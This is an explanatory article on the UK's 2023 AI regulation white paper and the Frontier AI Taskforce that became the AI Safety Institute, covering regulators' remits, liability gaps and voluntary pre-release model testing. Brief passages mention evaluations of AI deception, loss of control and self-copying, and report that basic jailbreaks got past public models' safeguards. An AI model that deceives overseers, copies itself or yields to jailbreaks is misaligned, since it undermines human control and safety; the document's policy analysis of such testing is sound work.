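# The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and its 2023 white paper on AI regulation

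## How the white paper proposed to regulate AI

The UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left artificial intelligence (AI) to existing regulators, which were to apply five general principles without any new law. That month, the government also announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. It was later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and became a research team that tested the most advanced AI models for serious risks.

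The white paper and the Taskforce both belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created in February 2023 from parts of two older departments. The UK government's *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023) announced the change and listed both public research spending and a "pro-innovation approach to regulating AI" among DSIT's priorities. The ministers who wrote the rules for AI were therefore also responsible for building up British AI. Michelle Donelan, DSIT's first Secretary of State, presented the white paper and the Taskforce together to the House of Commons in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (2023). She described the Taskforce at that point as a team from government and industry that would direct investment in foundation models. By September, the Frontier AI Taskforce's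 *first progress report* (2023) gave its mission as evaluating risk "at the frontier of AI".

The UK Parliament's glossary entry *White Papers* defines a white paper as a government policy document that sets out proposals for future legislation, sometimes with a draft bill, so that people can comment before a bill goes to Parliament. The 2023 AI white paper opened a consultation that ran until 21 June 2023, but it included no draft bill, and its main proposal was to begin without legislation.

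A foundation model is an AI model trained on a vast quantity of data that can be adapted to many different tasks. The UK government's April 2023 press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, gave ChatGPT and Google Bard as examples. Later that year, the government took up the term "frontier AI", which its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. What counts as frontier AI therefore changes as models improve. In October 2023, the term mainly meant foundation models consisting of very large neural networks, according to the government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). It did not cover smaller and older foundation models.

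### From principles to guidance

Businesses had complained to the government that AI already came under a patchwork of laws and that they struggled to tell which ones applied. The government illustrated the problem with a fictional insurer that wants to use an algorithm to set premiums. The insurer has to consider data protection, equality and consumer law, as well as the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and there is little coordination between the bodies that enforce them. The government wanted to bring some order to this without passing a statute.

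It would begin by issuing five principles, which build on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work securely and reliably throughout their lives, and the people responsible should keep assessing and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when, how and why an organisation uses an AI system, and to understand its decisions to a degree that suits the risk.
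- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the AI they supply or use, and it should be clear who answers for it at each stage.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

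The principles were non-statutory, so they placed no new legal duty on regulators or companies. Under the last principle, the government said its approach would not create new rights or routes to redress for the time being, though regulators were to explain more clearly what remedies already existed for people harmed by AI.

Each regulator would then interpret the principles within its own remit, using the laws and powers it already had. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would look at personal data, for instance, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) at discrimination. An annex to the white paper leaves it to regulators to decide where fairness is relevant, "which it may not always be". Regulators would also have to settle conflicts between principles. For example, it can be hard to check whether an algorithm treats groups fairly without access to sensitive personal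 data about the people in them.

Regulators would then publish guidance, which would be most companies' first contact with the framework. The guidance was to explain how the principles fit with existing law and how to comply with them. Regulators with overlapping remits were to write it jointly. The government wanted the key regulators to publish within a year, and promised them initial guidance within six months. That initial guidance, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024), came out on 6 February 2024, more than ten months after the white paper. It said that the principles were voluntary and that regulators could ultimately decide how to consider them. Data Protection Report's *At last, UK Government publishes its White Paper on AI*, a legal commentary published around the same time as the white paper, had warned that nobody could judge how strict the UK's approach was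 until the regulators' guidance appeared. It said severe guidance was unlikely because the government was so anxious not to stifle innovation.

Regulators who work separately can contradict one another or leave gaps. The UK government therefore kept some tasks, called the central functions, for itself. It would monitor and evaluate the framework as a whole, help regulators apply the principles coherently, assess risks across the economy and keep a register of them, and watch for new developments. It would also educate businesses and the public, keep the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries, and support innovators, partly through a "sandbox" in which regulators help firms bring new products to market.

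Much of the central team's work would be to watch for gaps in regulation. A footnote in the white paper gives the example of legal services, whose regulators oversee only six "reserved" activities. A company could therefore offer an AI system that writes wills or contracts without their oversight. Where a serious risk fell into such a gap, the team would identify a remedy, such as a change to a regulator's remit or, if necessary, new legislation, but the white paper gave it no power to close the gap itself.

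After a first period without statute, the government expected to introduce a law, "when parliamentary time allows", requiring regulators to have due regard to the principles. The duty would be light, because a regulator would only have to show that it had taken the principles into account, and could still conclude that its sector needed no action on a particular one. The government said it would consider exemptions, for example for regulators working on national security, and would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the framework worked without it. Since monitoring was one of the central functions, the case for a law would depend heavily on the government's assessment of its own scheme. The government had not yet decided what result would count as failure, and planned to consult on metrics, and on any thresholds for further intervention, six to twelve months after publication.

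### Regulating the use, not the technology

The white paper's approach was based on "Regulating the use – not the technology", the title of its section 3.2.2. The UK government wanted regulators to consider the outcomes that AI was likely to produce in a particular application, rather than assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies. For example, software that finds superficial scratches on machinery can be fairly low risk even when the machinery is part of critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same regulation as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Regulators that focus on use can also weigh the risk of adopting AI against what would be lost by not using it, for instance in healthcare.

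This explains the unusual way in which the government defined AI. It gave no list of techniques. It picked out two characteristics that, in its view, create the need for a special regulatory response:

- Adaptivity: developers train AI systems on data, and the systems infer patterns that people often cannot easily see. They may also develop abilities that their programmers did not envisage. This makes it hard to explain why a system produced a given result.
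- Autonomy: some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. This makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result.

An automated triage system in healthcare has both of the characteristics the white paper uses to describe AI, adaptivity and autonomy. It predicts a patient's condition from medical data and recommends treatment, sometimes directly to the patient. If the advice is wrong and the patient suffers, it may be unclear who is liable, and the patient may find it harder to obtain redress. The government did not intend the two characteristics as a legal definition. It argued that it didn't need one because it was not making blanket rules for any technology, and it left regulators to write more specific definitions for their own fields. That argument is fair as long as no legal obligation depends on whether something is AI. A statute with duties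 for AI developers would need a more precise definition.

The government decided against a new AI regulator because the risks of an AI system depend on where an organisation uses it, and the existing regulators knew their sectors. It thought a cross-sector body would add complexity and probably conflict with their work. The press release for the launch, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, named the Health and Safety Executive, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority among the bodies that would regulate AI instead. Some respondents to the July 2022 policy paper that first set out the approach had wanted a "Centre for AI Governance" to coordinate regulators, and others had wanted one existing regulator to take the lead. The government kept coordination in-house but accepted that an independent body might do it better in the longer term.

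The white paper's approach works best when an AI system has a defined use that falls under a regulator. It fitted foundation models less well because they have many possible uses, but the government judged it premature to take specific regulatory action on them.

### A worked example: Good AI Recruitment Limited

The white paper shows how its proposed system would apply to a fictional company, "Good AI Recruitment Limited", whose software automatically shortlists job candidates from their application forms. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers have not selected for certain positions in the past.

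At least three of the principles apply here: fairness, transparency and explainability, and contestability and redress. No single regulator covers them all. The UK government would therefore support and encourage the EHRC and the ICO to work with the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which oversees recruitment agencies, and to issue joint guidance on AI in recruitment. That guidance could clarify what information a firm should provide when it introduces a shortlisting system, and what supply chain checks it should make, such as due diligence or an impact assessment. It could also suggest proportionate ways to detect, reduce and monitor bias, and ways for candidates to contest a result. For more detail, it might refer the firm to published technical standards. The white paper names one on transparency and one on bias.

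The firm might then tell applicants that software does the initial screening, ask its supplier for evidence of how the system performs, compare shortlisting rates between groups, and let rejected candidates request another review. A firm that wanted to behave well would benefit from having one document to follow instead of several bodies of law to interpret.

The white paper does not work through what would happen if a firm ignored the guidance. The principles added no penalty of their own, so a regulator would have to rely on laws that already applied to the firm, chiefly the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law. Those laws are fairly strong in recruitment, so recruitment was a favourable example for the government to choose.

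### The case for waiting, and a doubt about powers

The government gave several reasons for starting without legislation, and relied most on the *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023), a government review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. According to the white paper, Vallance had highlighted that rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation. In the review, however, Vallance reported this warning as industry's view, and it concerned emerging digital technologies in general. On AI, he mostly urged speed. Companies had told him that the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the top places to build foundational AI companies, while other countries were moving faster to offer clarity. He wanted a multi-regulator sandbox operating within six months. The review is good evidence of what technology companies wanted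 in early 2023, but much weaker evidence of how early AI legislation would have affected them.

Industry had said much the same in response to the 2022 policy paper, strongly preferring non-statutory measures at first because they were flexible and less burdensome. The UK government worried particularly about small firms, which often cannot afford both to comply with complicated rules and to develop new products. In 2019, 98.8% of businesses in the digital sector had fewer than 50 employees. Donelan also argued that a non-statutory framework would let the government adjust quickly as AI changed, noting that public awareness of generative AI had jumped within a few months. She placed the approach between "more rigid" regulation and the view that there was no need to intervene.

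These are reasonable grounds for caution, but uncertainty also burdens small firms, and the government had cited it as a reason to act. Guidance would remove only part of that uncertainty, because regulators might not issue it or apply the principles behind it. Some respondents in 2022 feared that a non-statutory framework would be unenforceable.

Some regulators told the government that they lacked the statutory basis to consider applying the principles. Regulators act under powers that Parliament has given them, and the government did not plan to extend any regulator's remit. It acknowledged in a footnote that a regulator trying to enforce a principle beyond its existing remit and powers might face a legal challenge. Vallance's review for the government had already found that regulators differed in their powers to deal with AI and in how far they had begun to do so. Many also had too few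 staff who understood the technology.

The proposed duty would have met part of this objection, because a regulator legally required to have due regard to the principles would have had little reason to doubt that it was allowed to consider them. But the duty would not have given regulators the power to enforce the principles, and the government conceded that "broader legislative changes" might be needed where existing law stopped a regulator from applying one.

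## Where general-purpose models fell outside the regulators' remits

The UK government was not confident that any regulator would be responsible for large language models (LLMs), the kind of foundation model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It said so in section 3.3.3 of the white paper and the accompanying case study, but decided not to act yet.

The framework covered LLMs because they are adaptive and autonomous, the two characteristics by which the government defined AI. But they have so many possible uses that the government thought them "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator". A small number of organisations develop foundation models, and many more businesses adapt them or build them into search engines, medical devices, and financial and legal services. A defect in one model can therefore spread quickly to every product based on it. The medical devices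 regulator could deal with a faulty diagnostic tool and the Financial Conduct Authority with a faulty financial one, but each would see only the product in its own field, and neither supervised the model that caused the fault.

The government also accepted that researchers did not agree on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even how capable they are. It concluded that specific regulatory action would be "premature", because it might stifle innovation and keep businesses from adopting AI. Such uncertainty is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules, but a much weaker reason not to make companies tell the government what they know about their own models.

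Regulators could still issue guidance to LLM developers, for instance on telling users when they are dealing with AI and disclosing what data a model was trained on. Data protection law also applies to a developer that trains a model on personal data, whatever customers later do with the model. But no regulator had the job of checking whether a model could do something dangerous.

The government had faced a gap in regulators' remits before. Britain keeps its roads safe partly by licensing human drivers, which does not work for self-driving cars. The white paper cites this as a problem that regulators could not solve alone. The government had responded by setting up a dedicated unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, and publishing a plan. This was easier for cars than for general-purpose models, because it was clear what cars were for and which department should deal with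 them.

### Who should answer for a harmful model

Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot that a small firm has built on a large company's model, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The clinic, the small firm or the model's developer might be at fault. The UK government started from the view that legal responsibility should go to whoever is best able to identify, assess and mitigate the risk, but found this hard to apply to AI supply chains:

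- Developers: too much responsibility for foundation model companies, on the grounds that third parties could use their models in many contexts, "would hamper innovation".
- Deployers: liability that fell wrongly on a business using AI it had not developed could stifle adoption.

Existing laws assign duties to specific roles. Data protection law distinguishes between data controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and data processors, who handle it for them. Product safety law assigns duties to producers and distributors. It was unclear how responsibility for the five principles would or should be assigned to these roles. The government said it was "too soon to make decisions about liability", left the law unchanged and promised to consult technicians and lawyers.

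The government's two worries were both about giving one party too much responsibility, and neither rules out sharing it. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) records that DeepMind, a leading developer now part of Google DeepMind, said responsibility should be spread along the supply chain according to where harm was most likely to arise and what each company could practically do. Some respondents to the 2022 policy paper had gone further, arguing that rules aimed at foundation models would help innovation by reducing smaller companies' liability. The government replied that regulators were best placed to begin allocating liability in their own sectors. This does not help much with general-purpose models, because they did not belong to a sector.

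### Two stopgaps

The white paper proposed a central risk function, a team inside government that would identify, prioritise and monitor AI risks that cut across regulators' remits. The team's work would include "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks) and AI biosecurity risk, for example that AI might help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

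The government wanted the team to include skilled computer scientists and to learn from industries with well-developed risk management, including from how they record failures and near misses. It also said that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". Such tolerance is sensible for an online shop's chatbot, which can fail many times without much damage while its owner learns to improve it, but it is less helpful when the risk is a biological catastrophe, where there may be few near misses to learn from and a single failure would be intolerable.

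The UK government's second stopgap, which was only an idea, was to monitor "compute", the computing power used to train LLMs, because officials can measure and control it far more easily than data or skilled staff. A law might require developers to report their largest models, though the government did not propose a threshold. In question F2 of the consultation, it asked whether respondents agreed that measuring compute was a potential tool for governing foundation models.

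Unlike the rest of the white paper, a duty to report compute would have depended on the model rather than its use. The government could have learned about a powerful model before any business had adopted it. But compute is only a rough measure of the size of a training effort, so someone would still have to test whether the model could help make a pathogen. The government also recognised that compute would be a poorer guide to who had access to powerful models if development became increasingly open-source, since people can download and run an open model without training it.

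### A hypothetical case: help with a dangerous biological task

The following case is hypothetical. In the summer of 2023, a company releases a new general-purpose model through its own chat website. No hospital, bank or other business has built anything on it yet. A user with some training in biology finds that the model gives useful help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Under the white paper's framework, the case would go roughly as follows:

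1. The framework covers the model, which is adaptive and autonomous. The principle of safety, security and robustness calls on developers to keep identifying and managing risks, but it is non-statutory, so the company has no new duty to test for biological risks or to report what it finds.
2. The next task is to find a responsible regulator. Regulators apply the principles to uses of AI within their remits, and here there is no use in any sector. The Information Commissioner's Office can ask about personal data. The Health and Safety Executive oversees laboratories that handle pathogens, but not a company that runs a chatbot. Nobody has a duty to take the case.
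3. Several regulators could write joint guidance for LLM developers. They would have to volunteer for this, and the company could ignore the guidance unless it reflected an existing law.
4. The central risk function has biosecurity on its list, so it is the natural place for the problem to go. But it has no right to demand the model or the company's test results, and might hear about the problem from a journalist.
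5. If the team does find out, it can recommend a new remit or a new law. It cannot order the company to fix the model or withdraw it. Ministers can ask the company to do so, or go to Parliament.

The framework therefore fails at step 2, where no regulator has a duty to act, and at step 5, where the one team meant to look for such risks has no power to stop them. The proposed duty to have due regard to the principles would not have changed this, because it would have bound regulators, not developers. Criminal law could deal with a user who tried to make a weapon, but it did not require the company to check beforehand whether its model would help.

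In November 2023, the Bishop of Leeds, a member of the House of Lords, raised a similar problem with Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI. The bishop asked what sanction there was if businesses declined to implement the government's safety suggestions (Communications and Digital Select Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Camrose answered that they might be breaking an existing rule, which would carry its own sanctions. If not, he said, their refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate, and quickly. In the biological case, the government would get this evidence when the model was already in public use.

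People disagreed in 2023 about how seriously to take such scenarios. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and Richard Moulange, a Cambridge researcher, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI could threaten security in several ways, including through the development of novel biological or chemical weapons. The committee also quoted Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, who had warned that a focus on AGI crowded out rational discussion of any other outcome. Her objection is reasonable, but the biological risk does not depend on AGI, only on a model that knows a good deal of biology and a person who wants to misuse it.

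### The critics of 2023 and the government's replies

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023, criticised the white paper in detail. The institute, an independent research body, drew on two expert roundtables, a national survey and legal analysis commissioned from the law firm AWO. It welcomed the money and attention the government was giving to AI safety, but found that the government had not explained how the principles would apply in many sectors. Large parts of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated, so it was unclear who would scrutinise AI there, as Computer Weekly reported in *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Regulators' powers also varied, and many could not force developers and users to comply with all the principles.

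Several of the institute's 18 recommendations would have helped with the hypothetical case. It wanted mandatory reporting by foundation model developers operating in the UK or selling to UK organisations, so the government would not have had to rely on journalists or goodwill for information. It asked the government to explore a common set of powers for regulators and a capability to regulate developers before harm occurs. It also wanted the government to clarify liability law and set aside parliamentary time for legislation on foundation models as soon as possible. It doubted that international agreements, which the government was pursuing through a planned AI safety summit, would make AI safer unless domestic rules changed how developers behaved.

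When the Communications and Digital Select Committee asked about mandatory safety tests, Camrose said the government had no philosophical objection to legislation if knowledge and evidence supported it, but that for frontier AI the evidence did not yet exist anywhere in the world. He expected binding requirements eventually but gave no date. Lizzie Greenhalgh, the DSIT official in charge of AI regulation, added that voluntary agreements let the government start work immediately, whereas legislation "can take a while".

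Greenhalgh's argument is a good one for the first months, and the government did obtain voluntary access to some companies' models for testing. Camrose's argument is harder to accept. At the same hearing, another DSIT official, Sam Cannicott, said that really only industry was evaluating frontier models "at the moment". If the companies held most of the evidence, a duty to report would have been one way to get it, and the government did not need to know exactly how dangerous the models were before asking for it.

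The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises DSIT, published its interim report at the end of August 2023. The report set out twelve challenges for AI governance, including liability and existential risk. The MPs called the white paper a welcome "initial effort" and thought it sensible to start with existing regulators, since new ones take time to set up. But they warned that the approach already risked falling behind the pace of AI development and might need a more developed central coordinating function.

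The MPs' two main requests were a gap analysis of the regulators, covering their resources and whether any needed new powers, and a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, which would set out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament. They expected that if the government missed this chance, the next election would probably delay any new law until late 2025. The only content they specified for the bill was the due regard duty the government had already proposed. That duty would not have applied to developers, so the gap analysis was the more useful request for general-purpose models.

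Rishi Sunak had already told MPs in July that the government could "probably do lots of this without legislation", at least at first, by getting access to models and evaluating their safety. The King's Speech contained no AI bill. The government's formal reply came out on 16 November as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *First Special Report* (2023). According to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the government agreed with all twelve challenges and acknowledged that many of them, including liability, arose from or were made worse by foundation models or frontier AI. It still did not want to rush to legislate before it had learned more about what AI could do. *AI Governance Update*, by the law firm Bristows, described much of the reply as a repetition of earlier statements.

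Liability remained unsettled. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that LLMs would "cloud the issue" and that the new AI Safety Institute, the Taskforce's permanent successor, was looking into it. In its final report in May 2024, the Commons committee still asked the government to clarify who was liable for harmful uses of AI and to publish the results of its gap analysis, according to Lewis Silkin's *Governing the ungovernable report on the governance of AI published*. By then, the government had conceded that its framework could miss the risks of the most capable models. The compute proposal was still not a legal duty in January 2025. At that point, the government was promising only to consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's legal news report *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology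 Committee report* (2025).

By November 2023, the central risk function existed as a team within DSIT, separate from the AI Safety Institute. Its staff included economists, AI forecasters, and people from regulators and legal backgrounds. Greenhalgh told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that it considered all AI risks, including those from wider adoption. She did not know its budget, whereas the institute had £400 million committed to it over the rest of the decade. The team's main product was to be the AI risk register, which Greenhalgh said was due around a year after the white paper. The team would depend on the institute's tests for independent knowledge of what frontier models could do.

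## What the Taskforce did and what it had no power to do

By autumn 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was part of DSIT, was preparing to check whether general-purpose models could help someone do serious harm. No regulator had this job. The government had set up the Taskforce for a different purpose, and never gave it the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

### From building AI to testing it

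The government first announced the Taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh, its March 2023 update of foreign and security policy. Paragraph 92 of the white paper cites that announcement as its source for the plan to build British capability in foundation models. The AI Council, an independent committee, had advised the government since 2019. According to the Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), its members had already pressed for rapid action on national capability in a memo of December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

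On 24 April, the UK government committed £100 million, which it planned to spend on foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement. It expected the first public service pilots within six months. It wanted "sovereign" capability, roughly AI under the UK's own control, and promised to build in safety from the start, "in line with" the white paper. At this stage, the government treated safety mainly as a quality British AI should have, so the Taskforce fitted easily with a policy of encouraging adoption.

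The Taskforce's emphasis shifted towards safety in June. On 7 June, Rishi Sunak announced that the UK would host a global summit on AI safety, and on 18 June the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the Taskforce. Safety research was to be a key focus in the months before the summit, according to its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 7 September, Hogarth announced the new name, Frontier AI Taskforce, citing the risks of frontier models.

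The Taskforce's adoption work continued after it was renamed. In its statement to MPs on 19 September, recorded in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the government still gave the Taskforce three jobs: safety research, strengthening UK capability and finding uses for frontier models in the public sector. A week earlier, Baroness Harding had asked Hogarth whether the Taskforce was working on risks rather than opportunities. He told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that it was "a sequencing challenge" and that national security risks came first because ignoring them could have serious consequences.

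The Taskforce never reached the later part of that sequence. In November it became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over the work on public sector uses and UK capability, according to the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Cost was probably one reason a British frontier model did not get far. Hogarth estimated that training one would cost about $100 million, most of the Taskforce's initial budget, and he saw no need to hurry the decision.

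### How the testing was meant to work

In June 2023, several large AI developers agreed to give the Frontier AI Taskforce early or priority access to their models. The Taskforce named Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI in its first progress report. At the end of October, it was still working with the companies to secure the access.

With access to a model, researchers could measure what it could do and try to get harmful behaviour out of it, which is known as red-teaming. They could test, for example, whether it helped an attacker break into a computer system or a novice carry out a biological procedure. Officials could contribute secret knowledge about weapons that companies do not have. The results would go to ministers and other parts of government, including DSIT's central risk function, and to the developer, which alone could change the model.

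The Taskforce relied heavily on outside specialists. By 30 October, it had 11 partner organisations, including Gryphon Scientific and RAND, according to its second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, Apollo Research on deception and loss of control, and the Collective Intelligence Project on AI's effects on society. ARC Evals had experience of testing whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help.

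Hiring was the hardest part. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, and by the end of October it had 150. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Select Committee in September that he had 10 people with real frontier expertise, and that private employers were offering such people ten times the pay. Combined experience doesn't show how many models a team has tested, though it is a reasonable measure of a new team. The first results were ten-minute demonstrations at the November summit, on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

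The advisory board began with seven members. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers. Three members came from national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. Helen Stokes-Lampard was a practising family doctor. Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, was also helping to prepare the summit for Sunak. Harding objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth asked for patience and promised further appointments. In October, the Taskforce brought in Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, to work on its evaluations.

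The Taskforce followed the ordinary rules for public money, although Hogarth liked to call it a start-up inside government. It was part of DSIT, and the department's most senior civil servant, the Permanent Secretary, was responsible for the Taskforce's spending. DSIT ministers answered for it in Parliament. Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the DSIT Secretary of State, which gave him more direct access to Sunak than a department's research team would normally have.

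Hogarth's investments in AI companies were a difficulty. He was unpaid, and agreed to sell his personal holdings in firms that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee saw no suggestion of a link between his investments and the change in policy. But it criticised the government for setting no deadline to confirm that the safeguards were complete, and asked for this confirmation within six months of any similar appointment.

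### Two approaches in one department

By October 2023, DSIT was running two quite different arrangements for AI:

| | The white paper | The Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| What officials examine | How an organisation uses AI | What a model can do, whoever uses it |
| When | Mainly once AI has a particular use | Before and after a company releases the model |
| Who does the work | Existing regulators, with central support | One central team and its partners |
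| Attitude to evidence | Wait for it before legislating | Gather it urgently |
| Power over developers | Whatever existing law provides | None |

The most important difference is that the Taskforce existed because some AI abilities might be dangerous in almost any context, while the white paper focused on how AI is used. Both approaches can be right. A chatbot can give bad mortgage advice only if someone uses it for mortgages, but a model that can teach people to grow a pathogen is dangerous wherever they can reach it.

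The two arrangements also worked to different timetables. The Taskforce expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024. Under the white paper, the key regulators would only be publishing their first guidance around then.

Albert Sanchez-Graells (2023), a law scholar, wrote in *What's the rush* that the biggest developments in UK AI regulation were taking place outside the white paper's model of devolving the work to regulators. He called this a "displacement" of regulation. The term fairly describes where ministers' attention went, but the Taskforce took no work away from the regulators, since none of them had been testing frontier models.

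### Understand first, legislate later

The government's best account of how the two fitted together is *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given at the Royal Society on 26 October. Sunak said that AI might make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme and unlikely case people could lose control of it completely. The only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and they were competing to build the best models quickest. Even so, he would not "rush to regulate", partly on principle and partly because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would first learn to evaluate the models itself.

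The white paper had left the government waiting for evidence, and on this account the Taskforce would supply it. Hogarth had told the Communications and Digital Select Committee much the same in September. His core objective was "state capacity", by which he meant enough expertise inside government to judge a model without relying on companies "marking their own homework". He compared this with in vitro fertilisation, where public scientific knowledge had helped Britain set rules.

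Viscount Camrose told the Communications and Digital Select Committee in November that safety was a precondition for innovation, because people would not adopt AI unless they could trust it. He admitted that the white paper's tone had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety" and that the emphasis had since shifted towards safety, but he did not think the substance of the policy had changed.

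The two arrangements were therefore consistent, at least on paper. The difficulty was deciding when the government would know enough to legislate, since Sunak set no test for this and Camrose set no date. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute also rejected the premise that we do not understand AI, calling it "overly bleak" and pointing to years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. His objection is strong for familiar harms such as discrimination, but weaker for the abilities of models that companies had not yet trained, which were the Taskforce's main concern. But Sunak's own argument about competition between companies was a reason to require outside testing by law, and Parliament could have passed such a law without knowing what the tests would find.

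### What happened to the AI Council

The government had promised in the white paper to review the AI Council's role. The council held its last meeting on 21 June 2023, three days after Hogarth's appointment became public. According to the minutes of the AI Council (2023), the Secretary of State thanked the members and said the government wanted to keep using them as expert advisers. The public announcement followed on 7 July in the UK government's *AI Council* (2023).

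The Taskforce's advisory board did not formally replace the AI Council, though the timing makes it look that way. The government said that the council members' terms were ending and that a wider group of advisers would take over. In *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, DSIT minister Scully (2023) told Parliament in October that this group would be separate from the Taskforce but would complement it, and that all current council members could join.

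The council had advised on skills, data ethics, defence and regulation, and had helped develop the white paper, while the Taskforce's board advised on frontier AI. Camrose told the peers that a council that met quarterly had been too slow, because officials were always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last one. He preferred a pool of experts whom officials could consult as needed.

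This was probably quicker, but ministers can more easily ignore a pool of individuals than a standing committee that meets and keeps minutes. In September, the government also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a DSIT unit that worked on the responsible use of AI. Of the three groups of outside advisers, only the one on frontier AI still met as a board at the end of 2023.

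Camrose rejected a suggestion that the AI Council had failed to warn ministers about the new models, and his official Lizzie Greenhalgh credited the council with helping to bring about the Taskforce. The December 2022 memo supports them. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had sat on the council, told the peers he felt "a little annoyed" to hear that government had lacked expertise, since he had been advising it for seven years.

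### An institute that was not a regulator

Sunak announced AISI in his October speech and launched it on 2 November, at the end of the summit at Bletchley Park. The Taskforce's researchers became its first staff, Hogarth stayed as chair and the advisory board continued. AISI's functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, research AI safety, and share information between governments, companies and researchers. Its budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, and to get long-term funding it had to show that it still needed the money.

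The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in AISI's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not determine government regulation. Its evaluations were not pass or fail tests. It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

Some of this caution had a good scientific reason. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that it is absent, because a more skilful tester might succeed. A government certificate could therefore give false reassurance. This argument does not apply when testers do find that a model gives real help with a biological weapon. Someone could act on that evidence, but the government gave nobody a new power to do so.

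The case of the pathogen and the new chatbot in the previous section would have gone somewhat better with AISI in place. AISI's researchers might have found the problem before the public did, if the company had given them access. They would have told the company, which might well have fixed the model. But if the company had released it anyway, ministers would still have had to choose between asking again and going to Parliament.

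### Testing on the companies' goodwill

DSIT had to seek again, for AISI, the access that the leading companies had promised the Taskforce. It wrote in November that it "will seek" the same commitment for the new body. At the summit, leading developers agreed with a group of governments to work together on safety testing. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included endorsements from the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among others.

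Hogarth wrote in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a frontier model before its release. He reported "real engagement" from the leading companies. In April, his staff had examined publicly available models to assess their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards, and how well they could act on their own. They found that some models could supply knowledge useful for harm, and that basic "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, worked on them.

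This shows that voluntary access could produce useful results within a year. It is harder to tell how much the institute was missing, because Hogarth did not name the model his staff had tested before release or say how many others had come out without such a test. The tests on public models needed no special access from developers, so they are little evidence of whether the arrangement for unreleased models was working.

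In November 2023, Camrose defended the arrangement as a way to "test and iterate" before writing rules, and said it would also win the industry's support. He said the largest AI labs had all agreed to hand over their safety plans and models. When the peers asked about Chinese companies, he replied that none had signed up with the UK. The firms on his list were mostly American, plus Mistral AI in France.

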